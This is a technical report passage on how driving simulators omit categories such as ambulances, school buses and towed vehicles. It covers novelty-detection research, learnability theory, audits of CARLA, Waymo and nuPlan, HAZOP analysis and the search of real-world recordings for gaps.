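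An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer, so disagreement suggests that an input is novel. A density model learns how probable each image is and flags the improbable ones. Both methods rely on the observation, so neither can tell an ambulance from a van when the two produce the same observation. Adding more networks to the ensemble doesn't help, because they all receive that same observation.

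Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that classifiers are a poor basis for detecting new objects, even ones that look different, because a classifier learns only the features that help separate its own classes. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, just as training on streets without ambulances does not require a network to distinguish ambulances from vans.

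Larger networks did better but kept the same weakness. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and used their features to train a simple classifier to tell familiar images from novel ones. Even with examples of the novel images, which a real detector never has, the classifier could not separate the harder sets cleanly. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions improved its performance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one set of novel images hurt with others. A designer would therefore need to know what a missing category looks like to tune such a detector for it. Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles, bigger models and more data do not remove the basic mismatch, because being unsure which known class an image belongs to is different from doubting that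 it belongs to any of them.

Density models do not rely on a classifier, but they can assign higher probability to an unfamiliar kind of image than to the kind they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on photographs of house numbers. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means higher probability. Two other types of density model also rated the house numbers as more probable.

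A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles, so the effect does not run in both directions. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. A flooded road's smooth surface may be simpler than dry asphalt with its cracks and markings, so a density model could rate the flood as more likely than the dry road. This is a guess, because these experiments did not use road scenes.

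### When novelty can be learned in theory

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any method could succeed. Their detector $h$ trains only on known inputs and then meets a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ is novel. Its expected error is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on known inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on novel ones. Detection is learnable if some training method gets as close as we like to the best available detector, given enough data, in every world under consideration. In the main setting that they study, it must do so whatever the value of $\alpha$.

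They prove that this is impossible, under mild conditions, when known and novel inputs overlap, as when an ambulance looks exactly like a van. In the cost example, the cost of each fixed action is a straight line when plotted against $p$: $100p$ for driving on and 1 for pulling over. The lowest possible cost follows whichever line is lower, so it bends at $p = 0.01$. Anyone who must choose an action without knowing $p$ gets the cost given by a single straight line, which cannot match the bent one everywhere. The proof uses the same reasoning, with $\alpha$ in place of $p$. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, just as a simulator without ambulances contains none about $p$.

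Detection can also be unlearnable when known and novel inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a strong version of this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Their reason is that infinitely many worlds are consistent with any finite set of training examples, which generalises the argument from two worlds.

They also find conditions under which detection succeeds. One is that every novel input lies more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from every known one. The detector can then accept an input as known if it is within $\tau$ of some training example and flag everything else. It makes fewer false alarms as the examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable if the known and novel inputs don't overlap and at least one of the two groups has a sufficiently smooth probability density. But to say in advance how many examples are enough,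 one must also assume that the known inputs occupy a region of limited size.

These results are less pessimistic than those of Fang and colleagues, and they may help explain why detectors do reasonably well on many standard tests. But a designer who relies on $\tau$ is assuming how different the missing objects will look, as with the prior odds in Bayes' rule, because the training data cannot provide this information. An ambulance, for example, may differ from a van only by a light bar that fills a few pixels.

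*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to the AUROC measure. It finds that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training images, and advises against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Current detectors on street scenes

Driving systems usually need an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it, rather than a classifier, which labels a whole image. Developers train a conventional detector on a fixed list of classes and treat everything else as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, point out that this training teaches the detector to ignore unlisted objects. It often draws no box around them, so the rest of the system has nothing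 to act on and no sign that anything is missing.

*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) divides the task of detecting unknown objects into separating objects from the background and labelling the unknown ones as unknown. A detector will probably fail to separate a mattress in the road from the background. It is more likely to draw a box around an ambulance but give it the wrong label, because an ambulance closely resembles a van.

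Ilyas and colleagues tried to train a detector to recognize unknown objects in general. They had ChatGPT list objects that would be unusual in a street, including household items and animals. An image generator painted these objects into street photographs, and another network checked that they had appeared and drew boxes around them. The researchers then trained the detector with one extra class for everything unknown. They compared it with an ordinary detector, counting any box it drew as a detection, and with VOS, an earlier method that creates artificial unknown examples in the network's features instead of in the image. The table gives the share of unknown objects each detector found in three sets of real photographs, followed by the number of false boxes.

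| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.5%; 144 false | 60.9%; 6,772 false | 28.7%; 3,932 false |
| VOS | 2.9%; 17 false | 39.8%; 2,359 false | 17.3%; 921 false |
| With painted-in objects | 85.2%; 471 false | 57.3%; 1,222 false | 64.6%; 2,565 false |

This is a large improvement, and the detector became only slightly worse at finding ordinary road users. It still missed between 15 and 43 percent of the unknown objects and drew between one and three false boxes for each unknown object it found. Its training also depended on a list of unusual objects. Earlier work found that such training works less well when the unexpected objects a car meets do not resemble the examples, although Ilyas and colleagues found that accurate boxes mattered more than the choice of objects. Their test sets are useful for judging whether a car will notice debris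 or a stray sheep, but less useful for judging whether it will mistake an ambulance for a van.

### Novel objects and dangerous objects

A perfect novelty detector would still miss many dangerous situations, because familiar objects can be dangerous too. Articulated buses were familiar to Cruise's cars and school buses to Waymo's, so flagging unfamiliar objects would not have prevented either company's failures with them. The detector would also flag novel objects that need no special response, such as a van painted as a giant strawberry.

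False alarms also matter, because dangerous objects are rare. In the cost example, suppose that ambulances do look slightly different, and that a detector flags a fraction $h$ of them along with a fraction $f$ of other large white vehicles. If the car pulls over whenever the detector flags something, its expected cost per meeting is

$$p\,[\,h + 100(1-h)\,] + (1-p)\,f$$

At $p = 0.002$, $f$ must be less than about a fifth of $h$ for this to be lower than the cost of always driving on. A detector that flags 85 percent of ambulances and 5 percent of other vehicles cuts the cost from 0.2 to about 0.08, which is still 40 times the cost of a policy that can recognise ambulances. A detector that guesses, so that $h = f$, results in a higher cost than having no detector.

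### Learned simulators inherit the gaps in their recordings

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. It can still omit objects, even though nobody has to list them by hand, because it learns only from what was recorded. Two worlds that differ only in something the recordings never captured will produce the same learned simulator.

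*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives a measured example in which the data lack an event, a fall, rather than an object. Singh audited the Robotic World Model, a published system in which a four-legged robot called ANYmal D learns to walk. One network predicts the robot's speed, tilt and joint positions 50 times a second, and another predicts when the robot has fallen. The published recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of walking, and the robot never falls in it.

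Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained it on this recording and then trained walking policies inside it. In three rebuilt versions, the policies earned more simulated reward than a policy trained in the original released model. Singh then ran these policies in a conventional physics simulator, where they fell in all 80 test episodes. Inside the learned simulators, at most one of 512 episodes had ended in a fall. Even when Singh supplied the true movements leading up to a real fall, these simulators predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases.

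The policies' simulated movements were also far outside the recorded data, 6.6 to 7.9 times further from it than those of the original paper's policy. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward, and here it found movements that were safe in the simulator but would topple a real robot.

A simulator trained without examples of falls can also predict too many of them. Singh also rebuilt the model with five output branches and lowered the policy's reward when the branches disagreed. Trained on the same recording, this version predicted a fall in every episode by about the seventeenth step. Of the two policies trained in it, one stood still and the other fell every time in the physics simulator. Nothing in the recording can correct the model for predicting too many or too few falls, so details of the network's design may decide which error it makes.

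In the same audit, disagreement between the released model's five branches ranked prediction errors well but badly understated their size. The rank correlation was 0.90 at 100 steps, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The true outcome fell within one predicted standard deviation 4.6 percent of the time, against 68 percent for a calibrated estimate. Singh measured this on the recorded walks, which contain no falls, so the high correlation does not establish that disagreement would warn of the missing event.

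The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. The recording came from a simulator, and testing used a physics model that Singh built, not a real robot. Singh is an independent researcher, and no other group has reproduced the results. The results also do not prove that the missing falls alone caused the failures. Singh later generated 6 million steps of more varied motion, some of it from policies that often fell, but policies trained in the resulting simulators still did not walk. Singh attributes part of that failure to mistakes in scaling and training the new simulators.

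### Whether large pretrained models solve the problem

Developers no longer need to start from simulator data alone. They can build a policy on a large model already trained on photographs and text from the internet, which include plenty of ambulances. The argument from two worlds does not apply to such a policy, because the internet of a world without ambulances would have no pictures of them. This is a strong objection for common categories.

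A policy that receives only the position, speed and size of each vehicle cannot tell whether a siren is on. Even if the policy receives images, someone may still have to name the object. Open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever a text prompt describes, can locate many street obstacles without special training. But Ilyas and colleagues observe that the results depend on the prompt, and that nobody can name an unknown object in advance. A designer who prompts for "ambulance" must already know that the simulator lacks ambulances.

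The best published detector of this kind had average precision scores of 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7 out of 100 on three sets of street photographs. Average precision rewards finding objects with accurate boxes and penalises false detections. Detectors trained with painted-in objects scored 57.6, 29.4 and 39.2. Broad pretraining was therefore a good start, but it left many objects undetected, and training with painted-in objects improved the results.

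A driving policy will not learn to give way to an ambulance in a simulator that does not reward yielding, even if the pretrained network labels the ambulance correctly. The detection scores do not show whether a policy built on a pretrained model would yield on a real street. I expect pretraining to help most with objects that have a name and appear in many photographs, and least with unusual arrangements of ordinary things, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

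### Acting well despite unknown possibilities

Decision theorists have studied a related problem, in which an agent realises that it may not know all its options. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, which lists the possible states and actions with their probabilities and rewards. In the extended model, the decision maker is unaware of some actions but can take a special "explore" action, which may reveal one of them.

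Let $D(t)$ be the chance that the $t$-th attempt at exploring succeeds, given that one action remains hidden and all earlier attempts failed. Provided that no single attempt is certain to succeed, the decision maker can learn to act almost as well as possible exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(t) = \infty$$

If the sum is finite, the chances shrink so fast that the search may fail forever. Halpern and colleagues give the example $D(t) = 1/(t+1)^2$. The probability of still having found nothing after $t$ attempts is

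$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(i+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

which never falls below one half, however long the search goes on. This holds even if the decision maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it would pay. If the chances shrink more slowly, as $1/(t+1)$, the probability of failure after $t$ attempts is $1/(t+1)$, so 99 attempts reduce it to 1 percent. A constant chance is better still. It arises, for instance, when a program tries control settings for a helicopter at random from a finite list.

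The theorem concerns unknown actions, but a car that has never encountered an ambulance can already pull over. It lacks a state instead. Halpern and colleagues regard unknown states as no major problem, because a decision maker who reaches a new state can apply standard learning methods from there. But the decision maker must first recognise that the state is new, which is impossible when an ambulance looks exactly like a van. They also assume that the decision maker realises something may be missing and therefore explores, whereas ordinary training gives a policy no action for such exploration.

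The condition on the sum is still useful, if only as an analogy, for thinking about how to search for omissions. In a simulator without ambulances, every attempt has zero chance of finding one, so the sum is zero however long the policy trains. People who search outside the simulator have a better chance, but it can shrink quickly if they keep driving the same test route at the same time of day.

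## Checking the simulator's contents against lists of what the world contains

Designers can find many omissions without driving anywhere. They print a list of every kind of object the simulator can produce, then check it against someone else's list of what exists on real roads to see what is missing. The outside list can include ambulances, even if the policy never encountered one in training, because the people who compiled it have seen them.

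### Printing what the simulator contains

Every object that a user can add to a CARLA scene has a blueprint, a ready-made model with attributes such as color or walking speed. CARLA's *Actors and blueprints* explains that a blueprint library holds them all, and a few lines adapted from CARLA's *Content authoring* print the whole library:

```python
import carla
client = carla.Client()
world = client.get_world()
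for bp in world.get_blueprint_library().filter('*'):
    print(bp.id)
```

Driving datasets keep the equivalent list in a table or a file format. For example, nuPlan, a planning benchmark, contains more than 1,300 hours of driving recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A single database query in *NuPlan*, a notebook from the open-source driving library Tactics2D, returns seven object types for the dataset.

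Such a printout can make a missing category seem present. CARLA's *ObjectLabel.h* (2026) defines the labels that the simulator attaches to things in a scene, and one of them is "train", but the vehicle catalogue contains no train. CARLA's developers took this part of the label list from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. An auditor who checked only the labels would count trains as present. Attributes can also seem present when they are missing. According to a comment in CARLA's *WalkerBase.h*, part of the development code, a user who requests a pedestrian in a wheelchair gets an ordinary pedestrian and a logged warning if the wheelchair's files are missing. An auditor should therefore place one of each object in a scene and look at it.

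Teams also have to repeat the audit after upgrading the simulator, because categories can disappear. CARLA had no bicycles or motorcycles until June 2018, according to its list of releases. The version built on Unreal Engine 5, a newer graphics engine, lacks both again. Its catalogue lists 17 vehicles, including an ambulance and a mining truck, but none with two wheels. A team that switched to this version for better images would stop training its policy on cyclists, perhaps unintentionally.

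### Where outside lists come from

An audit starts with a description of the operating domain, which is the set of places, times and conditions in which the system may run. ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883 are standards for writing such descriptions. The description determines which differences between the lists matter, so the team running the truck in the container port can cross out school buses but must keep cranes.

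An auditor can use the six-layer model as a checklist, going through the layers in order and checking what the simulator has in each. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) lists the layers as (1) the road network and traffic guidance objects, (2) roadside structures, (3) temporary modifications of the first two layers, (4) dynamic objects, (5) environmental conditions, and (6) digital information. A freeway closure belongs to the third layer, an ambulance to the fourth, and heavy rain to the fifth. A simulator with a long catalogue of vehicles can look complete even if it has nothing in the third layer.

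The layer headings still need entries under them. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* adds an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things, their properties and the relations between them. Relations matter when looking for omissions because a list of objects can include a tow truck and a pickup but leave out the fact that one can tow the other. The layers have also changed between versions. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) describes one early version that had four layers and grouped road markings with the road, and a later version that grouped them with the traffic signs. Two people who divide an audit by layer should first agree on the version, or each may leave the markings to the other.

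Traffic law best fits this report's definition of a category because it names the things that require a special response from drivers. American state laws name school buses with their stop arms out, emergency vehicles with their sirens on and officers directing traffic, and many forbid driving over an unprotected fire hose. An auditor can search the traffic code of each place in the operating domain for every vehicle, person or object that triggers a duty, then check whether the simulator contains both the thing and the duty. Each place's code needs its own check because the rules differ. For example, CARLA had no support for driving on the left until September 2025, as @MattRoweEAIF announced, so until then developers in Britain lacked a basic rule of their roads. Traffic law also leaves out hazards that carry no special duty, such as a bus that bends in the middle.

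UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, contains prompts, which are items for developers to consider. Like the other lists, they are useful here because somebody outside the project wrote them.

The object types in other simulators, scenario formats and datasets are another source that takes little effort to check. OpenSCENARIO, a file format for driving scenarios maintained by the standards body ASAM, has a category for animals, as ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory* records. ASAM's *Class Pedestrian* lets scenario writers give a pedestrian a role such as police. Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting* documents a dataset with separate classes for buses and for bicycles without riders. Foretellix, a company that sells scenario software, distinguishes two kinds of trailer in its *Predefined enumerated types*. If a simulator lacks any of these categories or distinctions, its developers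 can ask whether it needs them.

### Generating entries with guide words

Designers can use guide-word analysis, usually called HAZOP (short for hazard and operability), to come up with entries that an existing list lacks. Engineers developed it for chemical plants in the 1970s. A team takes one item at a time, picks one of its parameters and combines it with guide words that suggest a deviation. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve (the item), its flow (the parameter) and "too much" (the guide words). The team then asks what could cause too much flow and what would happen as a result.

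*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the method to systems with learned components. It calls each item a node, meaning a function the system performs, and lists the common guide words as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". The team records each result as a row in a table, with columns much like those in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016). One row for a driverless car might read as follows.

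| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Predict the motion of a vehicle ahead |
| Attribute | Direction of travel |
| Guide word | Other than |
| Deviation | The vehicle travels in a direction other than the one it points in |
| Possible causes | A tow truck is pulling it backwards or at an angle; it is sliding on ice; it is reversing |
| Consequence | The car expects the lane to clear and brakes too late |
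| Safeguard | Prediction from the vehicle's observed motion |
| Action | Add towed vehicles to the simulator and test at several angles |

An analyst can begin this row without having thought of tow trucks, because the guide word suggests the deviation and the search for causes leads to the missing object. Applying "part of" to the same function gives a deviation in which only part of a vehicle moves as predicted, which leads to the articulated bus that a Cruise car hit.

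These rows are much easier to write after the collisions than before. Somebody has to choose "direction of travel" as an attribute, and that choice depends on expert knowledge. The guide words also need changing, because the HAZOP standard has none for the tasks of an automated vehicle. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that no systematic method exists for adapting them, that results become questionable when there are too many or too few, and that success depends heavily on the analyst and the team. There are also many rows to work through. Ten functions with five attributes each and six guide words per attribute make 300 rows, most of which will turn out meaningless or harmless.

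A HAZOP team looks for deviations from the intended design, so if it applies the guide words only to the car's own functions, and none of those involves hearing, it will not ask about sirens. To find omissions, the team should also apply the guide words to the simulator's description of the world. For example, applying "other than" to "vehicles behind the car keep to their lane and wait" leads the team to consider an ambulance.

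### An audit of three simulators

The table below checks three widely available research simulators against fifteen categories, many of them taken from the failures described earlier. The CARLA column covers release 0.9.16, the latest as of April 2026. The second column covers the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public set of recorded traffic, and Waymax, a simulator that runs on it. The table does not indicate what Waymo uses to test its own taxis.

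"Absent" means the simulator has no such object. "Shape" means it can show or store the object but has no behavior or response rule specific to it. If the object falls under a broader label, that label follows in brackets. "Full" would mean the simulator has the category, its behavior and the rule for responding to it.

| Category | CARLA 0.9.16 | Waymo motion data and Waymax | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
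| Ambulance with siren on | Shape | Shape (vehicle) | Shape (vehicle) |
| Fire engine at an emergency scene | Shape | Shape (vehicle) | Shape (vehicle) |
| Police car holding back traffic | Shape | Shape (vehicle) | Shape (vehicle) |
| School bus with stop arm out | Absent | Shape (vehicle) | Shape (vehicle) |
| Articulated bus | Absent | Shape (vehicle) | Shape (vehicle) |
| Vehicle towed at an angle | Absent | Shape (vehicle) | Shape (vehicle) |
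| Tram | Absent | Shape (label unspecified) | Shape (vehicle) |
| Motorcycle between lanes | Shape | Shape (label unspecified) | Shape (bicycle) |
| Wheelchair user | Shape | Shape (label unspecified) | Shape (pedestrian) |
| Person walking a bicycle | Parts only | Shape (pedestrian or cyclist) | Shape (pedestrian or bicycle) |
| Police officer directing traffic | Unsettled | Shape (pedestrian) | Shape (pedestrian) |
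| Loose animal | Unsettled | "Other" at most | Shape (generic object) |
| Construction-zone sign | Unsettled | "Other" at most | Shape (own label) |
| Fire hose across the road | Unsettled | "Other" at most | Generic object at most |
| Flooded road | Unsettled | Absent | Absent |

No entry is rated "full". Five entries are unsettled because they depend on CARLA's pedestrian models, props and weather settings, which its vehicle catalogue does not cover. A real audit would print lists of those too. The CARLA column covers only the simulator itself. Packages that run on top of it, such as the scenarios and penalties of the CARLA Leaderboard, can add a duty to yield, so an audit of a particular project has to include whatever the project adds.

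The objects missing from CARLA are the easiest to interpret. It has no trailer or tow truck, so its standard vehicles can't be arranged to reproduce the towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix. CARLA also lacked a wheelchair until engineers at the software company Itemis contributed one, partly to stop systems from mistaking wheelchair users for bicycle riders. Four years earlier, *X World Accessibility Vision and Autonomy Meet* (Zhang, 2021) had reported that people with disabilities were entirely absent from large datasets in computer vision and robotics. OpenSCENARIO's list includes a wheelchair, so comparing CARLA with that list would have revealed the omission. In CARLA's development code, *PedestrianParameters.h* now includes a "special type" field for pedestrians, like the one for vehicles, which could later distinguish a police officer from a passer-by.

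The Waymo data can include almost anything on the road, but it records little about each object. Waymo's *Motion* documents 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each, about 574 hours. Each road user has a type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist) and, for every tenth of a second, a position, velocity, heading and size. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, documentation for a conversion tool, also lists "unset" and "other" among the type codes. The format has no field for flashing lights, a siren or a stop arm, and nothing links a towed vehicle to the truck that pulls it. Laser and camera data cover only the first second of each nine-second window that researchers train on, so a stop arm that swings out in the fourth second is not recorded. The missing detail is partly Waymo's choice, since the company says its separate dataset for perception research labels trucks, buses and construction cones individually.

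A recording does preserve behavior. If an ambulance passed through a recorded scene, its box weaves through traffic while the other boxes pull aside, and a policy might learn something from these movements. Waymax, which uses the same minimal boxes according to Waymo's *Waymax* page, can lose this behavior when a program takes over the other road users so that they react to the policy. Waymo's *waymax.agents* lists the available programs. One is the intelligent driver model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between their speeds. *Waymax* (2023) illustrates it with four vehicles that brake behind a stopped one. An ambulance controlled by this model would brake and wait with them.

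nuPlan's seven types are vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, barrier, construction-zone sign and generic object. The last one includes animals, debris and permanent poles, so a deer and a lamp post have the same label, although only the deer may jump into the road. None of the 73 types of scenario that Tactics2D found in the training recordings names an emergency vehicle, a school bus or an animal. patk (2023), in *nuplan-devkit*, explains that an automatic perception system produced the boxes, which means that anything the system failed to detect is missing from the simulator as well. Geromichalos, in *Group common modules*, wrote an early version of the code so that any unlisted label becomes "unknown", which at least keeps the object in the scene.

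nuPlan also estimates the state of traffic lights from how the recorded vehicles moved. Suppose a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Because the vehicles moved, the dataset may record the light as green, and a policy would then be trained on what looks like ordinary traffic. The data includes the officer as a pedestrian but may contain no evidence that the officer overruled the light.

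nuPlan's scoring shows most clearly what a missing rule does. A planner scores zero in a scenario if it causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 meters into oncoming traffic or makes too little progress. Otherwise its score mainly reflects a weighted average of driving direction, time to collision, speed limit, progress and comfort. A cyclist therefore has a label, recorded behavior and a penalty for hitting one. Nothing in the score covers school buses, emergency vehicles or red lights.

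Consider a planner that approaches a stopped school bus from the opposite direction, in a recording where the human driver waited. The score for progress is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(p_{\text{planner}},\,c)}{\max(p_{\text{human}},\,c)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the distance covered along the route and $c$ is a small constant. The human covered almost no distance, so the denominator is $c$. A planner that waits scores $c/c = 1$. A planner that drives past the stop arm has a larger numerator, but the formula caps its score at 1 as well. If it stays in its lane, obeys the speed limit and hits nobody, it gets full marks for an illegal pass. For an ambulance the score can even punish the right response, since a planner that pulls onto the verge may score zero for leaving the drivable area.

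### Asking language models what is missing

Language models are trained on traffic codes, accident reports and many other texts, so they are an obvious source of candidates for a list. Several research groups have tried using them for hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA, a method that starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the hazards that could lead to them. The paper compares models from four vendors on the same hardware systems. The models' lists were similar in substance but differed in length. For automatic emergency braking, the listed losses included an emergency vehicle failing to reach its destination.

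The hazards listed in the tool's analysis of itself include fabricated or misapplied safety standards and undisclosed variation between runs. A designer who uses such a tool should look up every standard it cites, run it several times, and pool the answers. Agreement between models from different vendors is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because the models were probably trained on much of the same text and may share its gaps.

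*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) turns driving safety concerns into machine-readable "slices", such as night scenes or partly hidden pedestrians, and uses them to select test images from an existing collection. In a pedestrian detection test, selecting images by risk raised the discovery of critical failures from 34.0 percent, under random sampling, to 98.5 percent. This result does not measure how many of the hazards a model proposes are real, and no selection rule can find an object, such as an ambulance, that is missing from the collection. The protocol's reporting step is more relevant to omissions because it requires users to state where the evidence is insufficient, and a proposed slice with no matching images is a candidate omission.

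Neither result measures what share of a simulator's missing categories a model can find. Researchers could measure this by giving a model the contents of an old version of a simulator, asking what is missing, and counting how many of the categories added later it proposes. For example, CARLA added wheelchair users in release 0.9.16, so a model given the contents of an earlier release should propose them. But the model may have seen the release notes in training, so a fair test needs additions made after the model was trained or a simulator that was never public. *SAFARI* (2026) is an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, but general skill at hazard analysis would not show how well a model finds the gaps in a particular simulator.

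False proposals matter less here than false alarms do in novelty detection, because a designer can delete a useless proposal from a list in seconds. A list of 20 proposals is worth reviewing even if 19 are useless, provided the other is an important object the simulator lacks, such as a school bus. False proposals matter more if the designer has to investigate each one before rejecting it, or gets tired and starts rejecting proposals without reading them.

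### What a comparison of lists cannot find

Every list reflects its creators' priorities. nuPlan groups animals with poles, which is reasonable if both are simply obstacles to avoid. Its definition of a pedestrian includes wheelchair users, while ASAM has deprecated the pedestrian category for wheelchairs in favor of a vehicle category. The choice may affect whether a driving policy predicts that a wheelchair user will be on the sidewalk or on the road. Neither list is wrong, but an auditor who matches entries by name alone will find "wheelchair" on both and miss the difference. Lists also draw on each other, as CARLA's labels draw on Cityscapes, so the same omission in several lists may come from a single oversight.

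Combinations of objects are harder to check than single objects because there are so many of them. The fifteen categories in the table form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. A list of 100 categories forms 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, without counting different arrangements of the objects. Several of the failures described earlier, including the traffic break and the school bus violations, involved combinations of familiar things. Zhang makes the same point about wheelchair users, who are rare in recordings and far rarer in the dangerous situations that matter most, such as crossing a dark intersection.

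Designers can still choose which pairs to examine. They can write the required response next to each category, then mark the pairs whose responses conflict. For example, a car waiting at a school bus must stay put, but an ambulance coming up behind it requires the car to clear the path. A simulator that contains both vehicles can test this pair. Marking conflicts reduces thousands of pairs to a number that a team can discuss, but it works only for responses that somebody has written down. It would miss a towed pickup, which follows the tow truck whichever way the pickup points, because nobody would have written that next to "pickup".

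## Searching real-world recordings for what the simulator cannot reproduce

Designers can search recordings of real driving for things their simulator cannot reproduce, including things that a comparison of lists would miss because nobody thought to list them, such as familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements. Vehicles record their drives, and software flags short stretches that may contain such things. It then groups similar stretches so that people don't have to review the same thing repeatedly. People watch examples from each group, name any new category they find and count how often it occurs.

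### What the recording keeps

A search cannot find data that the recording system discarded. In nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, annotators drew a labelled box around each object. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team discarded every box that contained no laser or radar returns, because the object was probably hidden or far away. An ambulance visible only as distant flashing lights would have lost its box. The team also cropped the top quarter of every camera image because little there usually matters for driving, but this could remove part of a crane's arm or a hanging cable.

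A missing or overly general label does less harm if the company keeps the raw sensor data. A better detector can later find an ambulance in saved camera images, even if it was labeled "vehicle" or not labeled at all. If the company keeps only bounding boxes, details such as an ambulance's lights or a school bus's stop arm cannot be recovered. Raw data takes up a lot of space, so a company may save it only around moments that the car's software flags as unusual, which can miss an ambulance that the software mistakes for a van. Saving raw data from a small random share of all driving guards against this. The recordings still won't include sirens if the car has no microphone.

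### Objects that do not fit the format

A recording's schema is the fixed set of object types and fields in which the car's software stores what it detected. An open-vocabulary detector can search the same camera images for a much longer list of objects, taken for instance from the traffic code. This search flags an ambulance stored as "vehicle" because "ambulance" is not in the schema, and a mattress because the car's software drew no box around it.

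This method misses anything that is on neither list, and it also reports objects that are not there. In *RefAV*, a benchmark for searching driving recordings, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) found that the open-vocabulary detector GroundingDINO often drew a box when the described object was absent. They attribute this to its training, in which every image contained at least one object to find. They also built a search method on this detector and tested how well it could detect whether a described event occurred in a recording. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on recordings with and without the event, was 49.7 percent, no better than guessing.

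A program can also flag images without a list of object names, by picking those on which a detector is uncertain. The nuScenes team chose about three quarters of the 93,000 images in a companion dataset, nuImages, this way, focusing on rare classes and bad weather. They drew the rest at random to keep the dataset representative. Selecting by uncertainty misses objects that the detector confidently mislabels, such as an ambulance labeled as a van.

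### Replays that depart from the recording

Developers can also flag behavior that the simulator fails to predict. They place the simulated road users where the real ones were at some moment $t$, let the simulator move them for a few seconds, and compare the result with what happened. For road user $i$ and a look-ahead of $h$ seconds, the error is

$$d_i = \lVert \hat{x}_i(t+h) - x_i(t+h)\rVert$$

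where $\hat{x}_i$ is the simulated position and $x_i$ the recorded one. The program flags the moment if $d_i$ exceeds a threshold. The simulator has to control the road users itself, because if it merely plays back their recorded paths, the error is always zero.

Suppose a recording shows a car waiting across the road from a school bus, with nothing ahead of the car. A simulated driver that responds only to the gap ahead will set off. Accelerating at 1.5 meters per second squared, the simulated car will be about 19 meters ahead of the real one after five seconds, which is easy to flag. The recording doesn't need a field for the stop arm, because the rule missing from the simulator affects how the real traffic moves. The same comparison would also show a difference when real drivers pull aside for an ambulance but simulated ones keep their lane, or when a pickup moves backwards behind a tow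 truck but its simulated version drives forwards.

Most departures will have more ordinary causes than a missing object. A driver who stops to take a phone call produces the same boxes as one who waits for a school bus, so a reviewer needs the camera images to tell them apart. The method also misses any object that did not change how anyone moved during the recording, such as a fire hose on a side street that no car entered.

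### Silent comparison with a human driver

In silent comparison, which developers often call shadow mode, a person drives while the policy runs on the same car without controlling it. The software records what the policy would have done and what the driver did, and flags moments when the two differ by more than a set amount. For example, when an ambulance approaches from behind, the driver pulls over while the policy plans to stay in its lane. The comparison can reveal an object missing from the simulator even when the policy receives identical inputs for ambulances and vans, because the driver has information that the policy lacks.

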